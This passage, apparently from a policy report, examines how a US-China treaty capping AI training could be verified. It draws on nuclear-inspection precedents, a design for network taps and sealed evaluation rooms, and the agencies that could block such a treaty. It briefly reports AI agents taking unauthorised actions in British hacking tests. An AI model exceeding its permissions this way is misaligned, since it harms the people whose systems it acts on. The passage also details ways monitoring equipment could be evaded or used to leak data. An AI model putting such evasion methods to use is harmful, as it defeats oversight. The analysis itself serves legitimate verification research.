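Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA tried to build equipment that would satisfy all three. Both countries had plutonium left over from their weapons programmes and were considering placing it under permanent IAEA monitoring. Inspectors would have to confirm that a sealed container held weapon plutonium, but its exact composition and mass could be secret. MacArthur's *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* describes the task as showing that the plutonium matches its owner's declaration without revealing its secret properties.

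An *information barrier* is a combination of equipment and procedures that takes in a secret measurement and releases only an agreed, unclassified result. American engineers demonstrated one at Los Alamos in June 1999. A germanium detector recorded the gamma rays from a container. Each isotope emits gamma rays at its own energies, so a computer could work out the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, which is low in weapons-grade material. A second instrument counted neutrons that arrived together, because plutonium-240 emits neutrons in bursts when it splits. That count, combined with the ratio, gave the total mass of plutonium.

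The computers then compared these numbers with agreed thresholds to check whether any plutonium was present, whether the ratio was below 0.1, and whether the mass was large enough. The inspectors saw only a red or green light for each check. Shielded cases surrounded the system, and interlocks cut the power if anything irregular happened, which wiped the measurements from memory.

An inspector might learn something about the object inside just by timing the measurement, because a stronger source reaches the detector's required count sooner. To address this, the designers fitted the detector with a mechanical iris, like a camera's, that kept the count rate the same for every object.

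In August 2000 the Americans showed a Russian delegation a larger version, this time using it to measure a real component from a US nuclear weapon. The system checked six properties in about an hour, including whether the object held more than 500 grams of plutonium and whether it was symmetrical to within 15 per cent. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, the visitors chose a sample for a repeat measurement, saw how the system shut down if anyone tried to breach the barrier, and then examined the equipment up close.

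The 1999 system was neither certified nor authenticated. The 2000 system was certified for its American site, and its builders documented it as if Russia were going to authenticate it. The demonstrations therefore showed that a government could safely let such an instrument near a weapon part, but did not show whether the other government could trust its green light.

Diplomats supported the Trilateral Initiative for a while. *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001) quotes a call by the 2000 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty to "complete and implement" it. In September 2001 the US energy secretary, the Russian atomic energy minister and the head of the IAEA met in Vienna to review progress (IAEA, 2001). The Initiative ended a year later. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a summary of a Vienna seminar with two former IAEA officials, recounts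 that new administrations in Washington and Moscow declared the Initiative a success and left each state to negotiate its own agreement with the agency. Those negotiations never took place. *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014) counts 98 joint events over the six years. The Initiative produced a workable method and a model legal agreement, but the parties never used either.

The two officials, Thomas Shea and Laura Rockwood, considered the technical problems solvable and the Initiative's closure a lost opportunity. The immediate cause of the closure does seem to have been political. But Shea also listed as unresolved the question of how one party could authenticate equipment without making it less credible to the others. The Initiative ended before this problem had to be solved for real inspections, so it is weak evidence that it can be solved.

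The technical work continued for some years. Russia built an instrument that the two countries had designed together, and demonstrated it in June 2009 at Sarov, a closed nuclear city. The instrument was certified for the Russian site and had several features intended to help with authentication.

American engineers tried to build their plutonium detector from commercial products wherever possible, reasoning that an adversary is less likely to have doctored something that customers all over the world buy and test. This made the detector easier to build but harder to authenticate, because general-purpose products do many things that a plutonium detector doesn't need. The software for earlier systems fitted on something the size of a floppy disk, whereas the software for this one started from a disc of about 400 megabytes. The team also estimated an 82.5 per cent chance that the detector would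 run for ten years without a replacement part. That is respectable for one instrument, but among a thousand equally reliable network taps, about 175 would need a repair in that time, and each repair would again raise the question of who had held the device last.

### What Britain and Norway learned

Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007. They approached the custody problem differently, designing the device together instead of having one side build it for the other to examine. According to the two countries' paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), no nuclear-armed state had worked with a non-nuclear one in this field before. The Non-Proliferation Treaty limits what Norway may learn about weapons, so the partners used no sensitive weapon information at any stage.

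The partners produced a light, battery-powered box of standard electronic parts that checks only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 in a sample exceeds an agreed threshold. They wrote one version of its software in Ada and another in assembly code to find out which was easier to authenticate. Ada is fairly easy for people to read, but another program, the compiler, has to translate it for the processor. Assembly code is harder to read but much closer to what the processor runs. An inspector who approves the Ada version must also trust the compiler, since a doctored compiler could insert a hidden switch that doesn't appear in the source code.

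In autumn 2012 Britain and Norway tested the box on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, with inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, present. They then modified it to improve its accuracy and tested it again in 2014 on standard samples. By 2015 it could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. After eight years of work, the partners still called it a "research tool" and expected real use to be challenging. Rivals would probably need longer, because Britain and Norway are allies with little reason to sabotage each other's work.

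In a December 2010 exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, security restrictions caused a problem that better electronics would not have solved. The British played the nuclear state of "Torland" and the Norwegians played inspectors from "Luvania". The hosts withheld the building's plans and would not discuss how the warhead containers were made, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether their seals and detectors would work on the containers, or whether the hosts could fake a measurement. They left without fully understanding the building or its place in the dismantling process. Inspectors at a data centre would need cabling diagrams and power plans for the same reasons, and the company's security staff would have equally good reasons to withhold them.

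The partners came to distinguish *trust*, a belief about the other side's intentions, from *confidence*, a judgement based on evidence that one would notice if the other side broke the rules. A treaty between rivals has to create confidence where there is very little trust. Norway and the United Kingdom warn that inspectors who get to know their hosts may come to trust them and mistake that trust for confidence.

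They still recommend joint design, starting from a detailed specification of the data, analysis, hardware, software and conditions of use. They add that equipment designed without a particular treaty in mind may prove unusable. The same could happen to AI verification equipment, because its engineers are working without an agreed rule.

### Comparing devices that neither side shares

AI verification equipment has an advantage over plutonium detectors because its outputs can be compared exactly. Radiation measurements vary slightly from one to the next, but two computers that hash the same data must produce the same string, so each side can bring its own device and check that the results match. Cankaya, whose design for MIRI was described earlier, uses this to avoid any chip that both rivals would have to trust.

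Cankaya advises researchers to give very low priority to developing chips that both rivals can trust. A factory can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding components or changing the layout, and this is hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

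In Cankaya's design, the two sides share only optical and other analogue parts. The most important is the fibre splitter, which in its simplest form is two strands of glass fused together so that light entering one leaves through both. It has no programmable logic. Inspectors can examine a splitter under a microscope, or remove one without warning and take it to a laboratory.

The verifier supplies the network tap. The splitter described earlier lets the prover check that the tap sends only hashes. A malicious tap might still hide a message by slightly shifting the light's wavelength or the timing of its pulses. The signal therefore passes through the prover's gateway, which converts the light to electricity and sends out new light with its own timing.

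The gateway could change the hashes that the verifier's device sends. To detect this, a second splitter behind the gateway returns a copy of the gateway's output to the device, which compares it with what it sent, so neither side has to trust the internal workings of the other's equipment.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) works this out in more detail and adds a method for choosing random numbers. Each network connection needs unpredictable numbers for security, but whoever picks them could use them to encode a secret message. To prevent this, each side's device picks a number and commits to it before either reveals its choice. The system then combines the two numbers, writing 0 where their binary digits match and 1 where they differ. If the prover picked 0110 and the verifier picked 1010, the result is 1100. Neither side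 can control the result, and it is random as long as at least one of them chose at random.

The sealed evaluation room works on the same principle. It contains at least three computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They have different chips, software and suppliers. Splitters feed them all the same data, and a verdict leaves the room only if they agree. If the verifier's computer added a stolen secret to its verdict, that verdict would not match the others and would stay in the room.

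Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to guarantee that they are trustworthy. Cankaya pairs each chip with a small, simple device that the relying party made itself. The device gives the chip the inputs but withholds the answer that the prover recorded, then compares that answer with the chip's. A corrupted chip can't fake a match because it never receives the recorded answer. China could, for instance, use Nvidia chips to check an American data centre. The method works only if the prover, which supplies the inputs, cannot hide the answer in them.

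Requiring the computers to agree also gives each side a veto. A cheating prover could program its own computer to disagree whenever the other two found a violation. Each disagreement would trigger an investigation, but Cankaya does not specify the procedure, treating it as partly a political question. The verifier could also abuse the rule to leak information, since each time its computer deliberately disagreed, the missing verdict would convey one bit to someone outside. The parties would have to agree in advance how many disagreements are normal.

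Instead of these rooms, the two sides could use the jointly verified data centre that Harack and colleagues propose. Both could concentrate their best inspectors in one building, but the prover would have to send its data there. Cankaya prefers a room on each of the prover's sites, so that no secrets leave, even in encrypted form. But each extra room is another place from which the verifier might steal something, and Cankaya leaves open what the responsible authorities would consider safe enough.

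### What guards, cables and suppliers must still do

These designs reduce the need to trust chips by demanding more of the building. They work only if the tapped cables are the only way in and out. Cankaya therefore assumes continuous monitoring of the following:

- everyone who enters the data centre, and which devices they touch
- the outer perimeter and the cabling of the taps
- radio signals and sound from the servers

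Inspectors would also randomly check the optical parts, the sensors and any seals. Since both sides might try to recruit the guards and inspectors, Cankaya suggests that teams include people of diverse backgrounds who watch one another. The arrangement is plausible, but the optical safeguards could still be defeated if a guard looks away while someone connects a single cable.

Supply chains are an even harder problem. Cankaya says a party should never trust a chip made or assembled outside its own country, even after inspecting it. The United States and China could probably follow this rule for simple devices, but the third party in the evaluation room would need its own chip industry, which few neutral countries have. Cankaya also concedes that some processors, such as those that turn light into bits, can take security agencies years to secure even for one country's own use. That is hard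 to reconcile with the aim of installing the system within months.

An attacker could also tamper with devices in transit or during installation, and Cankaya leaves the details of preventing this for later. The same goes for the cable that carries the hashes away, which also needs guarding if the verifier's representative sits outside the prover's building.

Cankaya and colleagues have tested only part of their gateway, in a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Comparable devices have reached that speed, however, and the researchers expect that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

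They also calculate how much data a prover could smuggle out through the gateway. If the verifier has to tolerate small rounding differences when it reruns a model, a cluster of 200,000 chips could hide up to 40 megabits a second in its answers to users, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. The exact recomputation that Cankaya demonstrated for a small model would remove most of this capacity, so how far the tap can be trusted depends partly on progress in another part of the system. A prover could also signal by pretending that chips had failed, but if it kept to the usual failure rate, it could send only about a kilobit a day.

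### Research that both countries could share

Even if each side builds its own devices, the two governments would have to agree on how much traffic goes into each hash, what form a verdict takes and which optical parts are acceptable.

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how to conduct such research so that both countries trust it. The Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, published the paper on 24 November. The paper's twelve authors include American, Chinese and British researchers. They recommend turning broad goals into concrete, checkable claims, and describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. (Inspections, zero-knowledge proofs and network taps are plausible examples.) They want further research and testing, involving public authorities and industry,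 to find arrangements that both countries can accept. It is encouraging that Chinese and American scholars could agree on this much, but the Trilateral Initiative fell short even though governments and their weapons laboratories did the work.

IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. It also recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together to build the technical capacity for verification.

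Critics can object that joint work gives away secrets. Engineers who design a tap together may learn how the other side lays out its data centres and what it knows about breaking into them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that work on verification could help evaders, and that others could use the mechanisms for harm. Relations between the two countries make this worse. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports accusations of AI theft even as the two governments agreed to continue talks on AI safety. Sun's Tsinghua University commentary, *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, lists verification and the lack of trust among the obstacles to deeper cooperation.

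The British and Norwegian project answers part of this concern. Its members designed and tested a working instrument without exchanging any weapon secrets, and practised inspections in a fictional country. An American and Chinese team could likewise use a model that anyone can download and chips that both countries already have, so no company would need to contribute its own model or building plans. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, argue that the risk depends on the subject of the research, and that verification is one of the more suitable subjects. One precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests.

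A tap that relies on a secret design for its security would also not stay secure for long, because the prover will have the equipment in its own building for years and can study it there.

In the Carnegie Endowment's more cautious proposal, "AI safety in parallel" (2026), each country does its own safety work and shares a limited amount. This would suit Cankaya's system quite well, since each side has to make its own devices anyway. A single shared instrument would fit poorly, because a government that received a finished foreign design would have to authenticate it from scratch.

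Neither approach solves the problem of sharing attacks. If a team finds a way to defeat the other side's tap, its intelligence service would want to keep the method secret. Both governments might hold back their best attacks and announce that the equipment had passed. The two could agree to let either side reject a device without giving a reason. That would protect the secret, but a government that wanted no inspections could then reject every device.

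## Which agencies, inspectorates and AI companies must accept it

A government that can reject a device without giving a reason will first ask its own agencies, several of which may object. Some have legal power over treaties, exports or networks. Others have only practical power, because the system would not work without their experts or intelligence. AI companies are in a similar position, since they run many of the machines that a treaty would cover. A body that could block the system *accepts* it by formally deciding to rely on it or to let others install it.

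No AI treaty has gone through this process. American and Chinese law settle a few of the steps, and earlier arms control agreements provide precedents for others. The rest is inference from how these bodies behave now.

### The State Department's duty to report

Section 2577 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of State to tell Congress how well the government can verify the components of any arms control agreement the United States concludes. The section used to refer to agreements that could be "adequately" verified, but Congress removed that word in 1999. It sets no minimum level of verifiability, so senators judge whether the level the Secretary reports is high enough.

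The law can apply long before anyone signs a treaty. Once either government has presented a proposal to the other, the chair or the senior minority member of the foreign affairs committee in either chamber can demand a report on it. Two of these four people belong to the minority party in their chamber. An opponent of an AI treaty could therefore get its weaknesses into an official report while negotiators were still trying to fix them.

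When judging a concluded agreement, the Secretary must assume that the other side could use any method of concealment the text does not expressly prohibit. For a training cap, this means assuming that China could disguise training as customer requests or run an extra cable around a network tap. A careful drafter would prohibit these methods by name, which might produce a more favourable report but would do little to stop a government that meant to cheat.

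Once an agreement is in force, the Secretary must report to Congress any significant loss in the ability to verify it. For AI, this would probably include a new generation of chips that rounds numbers in a way the inspectors' emulator cannot reproduce, or better algorithms that let a hundred hidden chips do the work of a thousand. The Secretary must also report what share of the department's research money goes to verification and how many people each agency employs on it full-time, which would soon show whether anyone had prepared to verify an AI agreement.

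Section 2578 requires the State Department to document all communications between the parties. Such records might have helped in 1962, when American and Soviet officials disagreed about how many inspections an American negotiator had offered.

It is uncertain whether any of this law covers AI. The U.S. Code's *Arms Control and Disarmament* defines its subject as the limitation, inspection or control of "armed forces and armaments of all kinds". On an ordinary reading, a commercial data centre is neither. But the main argument for a strict cap is that a secret breakthrough could be decisive, and a government that makes this argument will struggle to claim that the cap is unrelated to armaments. Even if that claim succeeded, senators would probably insist on an equivalent report.

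### Treaty, statute or executive agreement

A formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate on a resolution of ratification, according to a reference work from ABC-CLIO. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can defeat it, which makes this the clearest legal veto in the American system. The Senate can also attach conditions. When it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required the President to certify that no sample collected in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory. A similar condition on an AI treaty would rule out one of the safeguards in Cankaya's design, which is that Chinese inspectors can take a fibre splitter home to examine.

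Congress can also approve an agreement through legislation. Under section 2573 of the U.S. Code (*Policy formulation*), a militarily significant limit on American armaments requires either the treaty power or further legislation. A president who chose legislation would negotiate the agreement and then ask both chambers to authorise it. Each chamber can pass it by a simple majority, but the Senate normally needs 60 votes to end debate, so 41 senators could block it, compared with 34 for a treaty.

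This route has precedents in arms control. In 1972 Congress passed a joint resolution approving the Interim Agreement on American and Soviet missile launchers. The Justice Department (1996) advised that Congress could authorise an executive agreement that substantially changed an existing arms control treaty, without the Senate's separate consent. That opinion concerns changes to an existing treaty, so it supports a new AI agreement only by analogy.

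A president can also sign an executive agreement without a vote. This would suit a warning channel, an exchange of testing methods or a joint trial of network taps in a government data centre. It would be a poor basis for a cap on training. Section 2573 would block it if the cap counted as a militarily significant limit on armaments. The next president could also abandon it, and the Geneva talks of 2024 did not continue after the government changed.

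Private companies complicate every route because foreign inspectors need a legal right to enter their buildings. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law on inspecting American firms until October 1998. A similar delay would be awkward for AI because, on the trend described earlier, the computing needed for a given level of ability would fall by more than three-quarters in 18 months.

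### Spies, soldiers and technical experts in Washington

The intelligence agencies separately judge how well they could monitor a treaty. When President Obama asked the Senate to approve New START in 2010, they did this in a classified estimate, while the State Department reported on whether the treaty was verifiable. For an AI agreement, they would presumably ask what they could still detect if the taps failed or China expelled the inspectors. A useful test would be to have analysts look for American data centres whose locations a few officials already know, and count the ones they miss. A pessimistic estimate would have no legal force, but it would give wavering senators a good reason to vote against the agreement.

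Once an arms control treaty is in force, the Defense Department has a legal role in raising compliance concerns. If the Secretary of Defense believes that another country's conduct is inconsistent with the treaty, and the latest annual report to Congress has not covered the case, a statutory note requires the Secretary to notify the President. The President must then promptly refer the case to the State Department for a review by several agencies, so the Defense Department can start a dispute without having the power to settle it. Before a treaty is signed, the department would probably be most concerned about the security of its own computers, and it could resist any verification system that let Chinese inspectors near them.

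Its officers also lack a clear rule to work with. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the Shenzhen understanding on human control of military AI would operate.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, might be the hardest to satisfy. Asia Society expects it to insist on a major role in assessing frontier models and says it has more bureaucratic weight than the other agencies involved. Its experts would want to attack a Chinese network tap themselves to see whether it could leak secrets from an American data centre. Since the agency also breaks into foreign networks, it would have the motive described earlier to keep quiet about any flaw in China's equipment.

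The Energy Department has the most relevant experience. Its nuclear laboratories worked on the sealed radiation detectors described earlier. According to Asia Society, the department and its National Nuclear Security Administration are also the only parts of the government that regularly run classified tests on frontier models. Since April 2024 they have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment for knowledge that could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. They have no legal veto over an AI treaty, but if their engineers refused to vouch for a verification device, few other officials would feel able to.

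The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, knows more about testing frontier models than any other American agency. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their models, but the agreements are voluntary and CAISI can only make recommendations. Its standing is also fragile. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing evaluations. CAISI could help define which models a treaty approves, but judging whether a tap is secure requires different expertise.

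An American executive order of June 2026 set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities and asked developers to hand over their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The test's secrecy would be a problem for a treaty that let data centres run only models that had passed it, because Chinese inspectors would be checking compliance with a standard they could not read.

Treaty drafters could easily overlook the Commerce Department's power over exports. On 12 June 2026 the department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees in the United States, from the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it had to disable both models, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). A similar order might cover a Chinese inspector who watched a frontier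 model being rerun.

Export rules also affect the equipment. In November, Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence, AsiaOne reported. To check an American data centre full of newer chips, Chinese engineers would want some of those chips to practise on, if only to build an emulator that reproduces their rounding, and Commerce would have to allow it. But the June order shows how quickly the executive branch can act on a company under existing law. A president who wanted verification might be able to make it a condition of export licences.

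None of these agencies clearly leads. The Treasury runs the talks with China because they grew out of Bessent's trade negotiations, but Asia Society notes that it has little background in AI and that Bessent's small staff will be stretched. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on the warning channel in the run-up to the September summit. The State Department's arms control bureau would be the natural agency to handle a treaty, but Asia Society doubts that an arms control framework can deal with the commercial interests. It expects a process of at least one to two years that leads to technical exchanges and small confidence-building measures rather than a single treaty.

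The President could stop the process at any point by not negotiating. Trump has argued that slowing down would help China catch up (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to regulate.

### Who could say no in Beijing

Under China's constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the congress's annual sessions, decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. A 1990 law on treaty procedure requires ratification of political treaties and of agreements that conflict with domestic law, while the State Council, China's cabinet, can approve many lesser agreements. A treaty that sent foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would probably need ratification on one of these grounds.

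China does not always ratify the treaties it signs. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and, like the United States, has never ratified it. But the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress is very unlikely to reject a treaty the Communist Party's leaders want, so those leaders would in effect decide before the committee voted. Asia Society thinks the important question is which officials can explain frontier AI to Xi Jinping and shape his view of its risks. Candidates include Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who sits on the party commissions for national security and cyberspace, and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who oversees science and technology.

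China's Foreign Ministry would be the most visible negotiator, but according to Asia Society it lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the agencies that manage AI. It led the Chinese side at Geneva in 2024, and ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* criticizes China for sending diplomats to lead where technical experts were needed. The first session in 2026 took place under the trade consultations, according to Global Times, and this brought in the Commerce Ministry. That ministry controls exports, but more powerful planners can overrule it in sensitive cases.

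Several regulators could raise objections within their own fields:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China registers generative AI services and requires security assessments of the models behind them. It would probably ask whether records of Chinese users' conversations could leave the country.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology deals with technical standards and industrial policy. It would want a system that works on Chinese chips and does not make data centres depend on American parts.
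- The Ministry of Public Security grades and regulates the security of company networks. A foreign-designed tap would presumably need its approval.

The Ministry of State Security, which handles intelligence, and the People's Liberation Army would have the same fears as the NSA and the Pentagon. The army follows commercial AI through its own channels, so a civilian ministry's promise might provide little assurance about military computers. No published rule gives either body a formal vote on an AI treaty, but it is hard to imagine Xi approving a device that the security services had called an American spying tool.

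China also needs somebody to test the equipment. The obvious counterpart to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as pivotal for China's governance of frontier AI. The association is a network of existing institutions and does not test models itself, although several members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, so American engineers might need a licence to send it a tap. According to Asia Society, China's technical institutes also do not seem to have the links with the police and security agencies needed for tests under classified conditions.

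Some Chinese experts are asking for evidence. Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University, writes about the difficulty of controlling capable systems in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Such experts could help persuade officials. But Chinese researchers have also said that a serious safety assessment requires access to the system, and Asia Society warns that Washington can easily interpret this as a demand for American technology. A design that lets Chinese experts check results without seeing the model would help, provided that they took part in developing the design.

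### Britain and a possible international body

Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power over American or Chinese data centres, but it is useful as a respected tester. Dong's article opens with the institute's report of 4 August 2026 that AI agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken 19 unauthorised actions in controlled hacking tests. It is encouraging that a Chinese scholar relies on British tests of American models. China might still object to Britain as the third party in Cankaya's evaluation room, because Britain is a close American ally and shares intelligence with the United States.

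No international body has authority over AI computing. The IAEA has experience with inspections, but its mandate is nuclear. China's World AI Cooperation Organization is very unlikely to reassure the US government. Scher and colleagues build their draft around a coalition led by the United States and China, and any inspectorate would probably depend on those two countries for its powers and funding. It could still refuse to certify results from equipment it considered unreliable.

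### The request of 28 July 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked for government help in slowing AI down if that became necessary. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks Washington to back work with other countries on the technology and rules that would let governments control the speed of "automated AI development", or AI systems doing AI research.

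The signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind; and John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines. Reuters reported that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative. The website soon listed 1,171 names, and the programmer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. None of the first 20 people listed worked for a Chinese company or for Nvidia.

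Fortune (2026) connects the request with alarm over an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face that OpenAI traced to its own internal testing. According to Fortune, the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at once. They might therefore accept verification if their competitors must too.

The statement commits its signatories to little. It does not endorse a pause, a treaty or a limit on training, or offer inspectors access to any building. The signatories were employees, and the website says their comments are personal and may not represent their companies' views. An executive who signed it could later refuse a network tap without contradicting it. Schulman went a little further in a comment, hoping that AI companies would begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government became involved.

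The treaty's wording also affects which equipment the companies are likely to welcome. A rule to pace automated research would depend on accounts, like those Lifland proposes, of how much computing goes into research. A cap of 10²⁴ operations per training run would need quite different evidence and would stop these companies from training new frontier models.

### What companies would have to put up with

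AI companies' first priority will be to protect their models. Amodo proposes that the parties agree on a few narrow claims to check, and that companies withhold model weights, training data, customer data, test questions and unrelated details of their buildings. It also says it needs companies and governments to tell it which claims matter most. An AI company could respond in ways that make the equipment less intrusive, or it could stall by not responding.

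Some of the secrecy may be unnecessary. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that the leading American and Chinese companies probably already understand the industry's general figures on computing, data and model design, so sharing them would hardly change the balance. This is plausible for industry-wide figures, but hourly records from one company's data centre are more sensitive because they could reveal when the company was training a new model and how large the model was.

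In Cankaya's design, the prover stores its network traffic, sometimes for months, so that it can answer a challenge. This would conflict with a company's promise to a customer, such as a hospital or bank, to delete the customer's conversations immediately. If the company deleted them, it would automatically fail any challenge that covered them. The volume of data could also be large, since a 100-gigabit link running at full capacity carries about a petabyte (a million gigabytes) a day. The parties could shorten the storage period, but inspectors would then lose the chance to recheck old records with better software.

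Unlike a passive splitter, a gateway that rebuilds every signal also stops working in a power cut. If a gateway on a data centre's main connection failed, traffic would either stop or bypass it. The company would reject a stoppage, and the verifier would reject a bypass because a cheat could fake a failure whenever it wanted an unmonitored connection. A spare gateway, with a sealed record of every switch between the two, might satisfy both parties. An AI company would want to see this setup work for months on live traffic.

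MIRI wants verification equipment to add less than 10 per cent to the cost of the hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent. If an H100 costs $30,000, a site with 100,000 of them has $3 billion of chips, so the limits are $300 million and $30 million. The 1 per cent limit is $300 per chip. If every chip had its own current sensor, that would have to cover the sensor, its installation and repairs. A tap shared by 300 chips could cost up to $90,000. Sharing equipment between chips is therefore the easiest way to meet the stricter target.

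Lost computing time can cost as much as the devices. Amodo estimates that wiping the working memory of a server tray takes 43 minutes, or 3 per cent of a day. If inspectors required this daily, the lost computing alone would be worth three times MIRI's preferred limit on hardware cost. A weekly wipe would take up about 0.4 per cent of computing time.

Cloud operators own many of the buildings but often rent the machines to other firms, whose traffic might pass through the same cables. They would have to rewrite contracts, and might prefer to move monitored customers into separate halls. An operator could refuse to allow a tap until a law or a government contract required one.

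Chip makers can obstruct a verification system even if they own no data centres. Recomputation depends on knowing how a chip rounds, and one update to Nvidia's mathematical library changed the results in Cankaya's tests. If Nvidia or a Chinese chip maker released an update without warning inspectors, honest operators might fail their checks. The chip industry has already resisted a much simpler measure. The Chip Security Act, a bill proposed in 2025, would require advanced American AI chips to carry a means of verifying their location, according to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* reports that trade groups called the bill's demands "burdensome", and that a House committee considered replacing continuous checks with periodic ones.

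Chinese AI companies have less freedom to refuse their government, but they can delay complying. China's National Data Administration reportedly met resistance when it tried to inventory companies' data, according to Asia Society. The companies would probably be even more reluctant if some of the information went to an American verifier. They also do not appear to have let government testers work as closely with their developers as American companies have with CAISI, so China would start with less practice.

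### Powers to block, compared

In the last column, "law" means a statute or constitution gives the body its power, "precedent" means earlier agreements or disputes show that it has the power, and "inference" means a judgement based on the body's present role. The questions and evidence are inferences unless the law specifies them.

| Body | Question it would ask | Evidence that might satisfy it | Power to block |
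|---|---|---|---|
| US President | Does the agreement preserve America's lead? | Proof that China is equally constrained | Legal: can decline to negotiate or ratify (law) |
| US Senate | Is verification good enough for this treaty? | State Department report, intelligence estimate, hostile tests | Legal: 34 of 100 votes defeat a treaty (law) |
| Both houses of Congress | Should we authorise an executive agreement and inspections of companies? | The same, with cost and privacy assessments | Legal: can refuse to legislate (law, precedent) |
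| State Department | How well can we verify each component? | Tests that assume every concealment not prohibited | Practical: must report, but has no vote (law) |
| US intelligence agencies | What could we detect without the equipment? | Trials on data centres with known locations | Practical (precedent) |
| NSA | Can the device spy on us, or be fooled? | Its own attacks on the final design | Practical (inference) |
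| Defense Department | Are military computers protected, and is China complying? | Agreed exemptions, access to monitoring data | Practical before signature (inference); can trigger a review afterwards (law) |
| Energy Department and its laboratories | Does the device work as specified and keep secrets? | Laboratory inspection, tests on classified material | Practical (inference) |
| Commerce Department | May foreigners use these models and chips? | Sealed rooms, export licences | Legal, through export controls (law, precedent) |
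| CAISI | Which models and tests does the rule cover? | Reproducible evaluations | Practical and weak (inference) |
| Chinese party leadership | Does it limit both countries equally? | Identical duties, approval from the security services | Practical and decisive (inference) |
| Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | Should China ratify? | The leadership's recommendation | Legal (law); unlikely to use it alone (inference) |
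| Chinese Foreign and Commerce Ministries | Can we defend the terms at home? | Agreement among the stronger agencies | Practical and limited (inference) |
| Chinese industry, cyberspace and public security regulators | Does it suit Chinese chips, data rules and networks? | Tests on Chinese hardware, data kept in China | Legal within their fields; use against a treaty is inference |
| Chinese State Security Ministry and army | Is it an American spying device? | Chinese-built devices, Chinese attacks on American ones | Practical and strong (inference) |
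| Chinese technical institutes | Can we reproduce the results? | Source code, sample equipment, shared test data | Practical and weak (inference) |
| UK AI Security Institute | Are the tests sound? | Full access to methods and failures | None over the treaty; can withhold help (inference) |
| A future inspectorate | Can we defend this result to both sides? | Records that both sides can check | Depends on the treaty (inference) |
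| American AI companies | What do we reveal, and do rivals face the same rules? | Long pilots on live traffic, cost near 1 per cent | Practical; can refuse until a law compels them (inference) |
| Chinese AI companies | Will Americans learn our secrets? | Checks that release only a verdict | Practical: delay more than refusal (inference) |
| Cloud operators | Will it disrupt or expose other customers? | Separate halls, tested spare equipment | Practical: control of the building (inference) |
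| Chip makers | What must we disclose or redesign? | Few design changes, protected technical data | Practical: expertise, updates and lobbying (precedent for lobbying) |

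## Turning accepted equipment into a working inspection system

Even if Washington, Beijing and the AI companies all accepted a network tap, an inspectorate would still have to buy hundreds of them, install them in buildings it doesn't own, keep them working and decide how to respond when one recorded something odd. The IAEA has done this with cameras for decades, and one of its failures shows how much can go wrong after equipment is approved.

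### A camera that passed its tests

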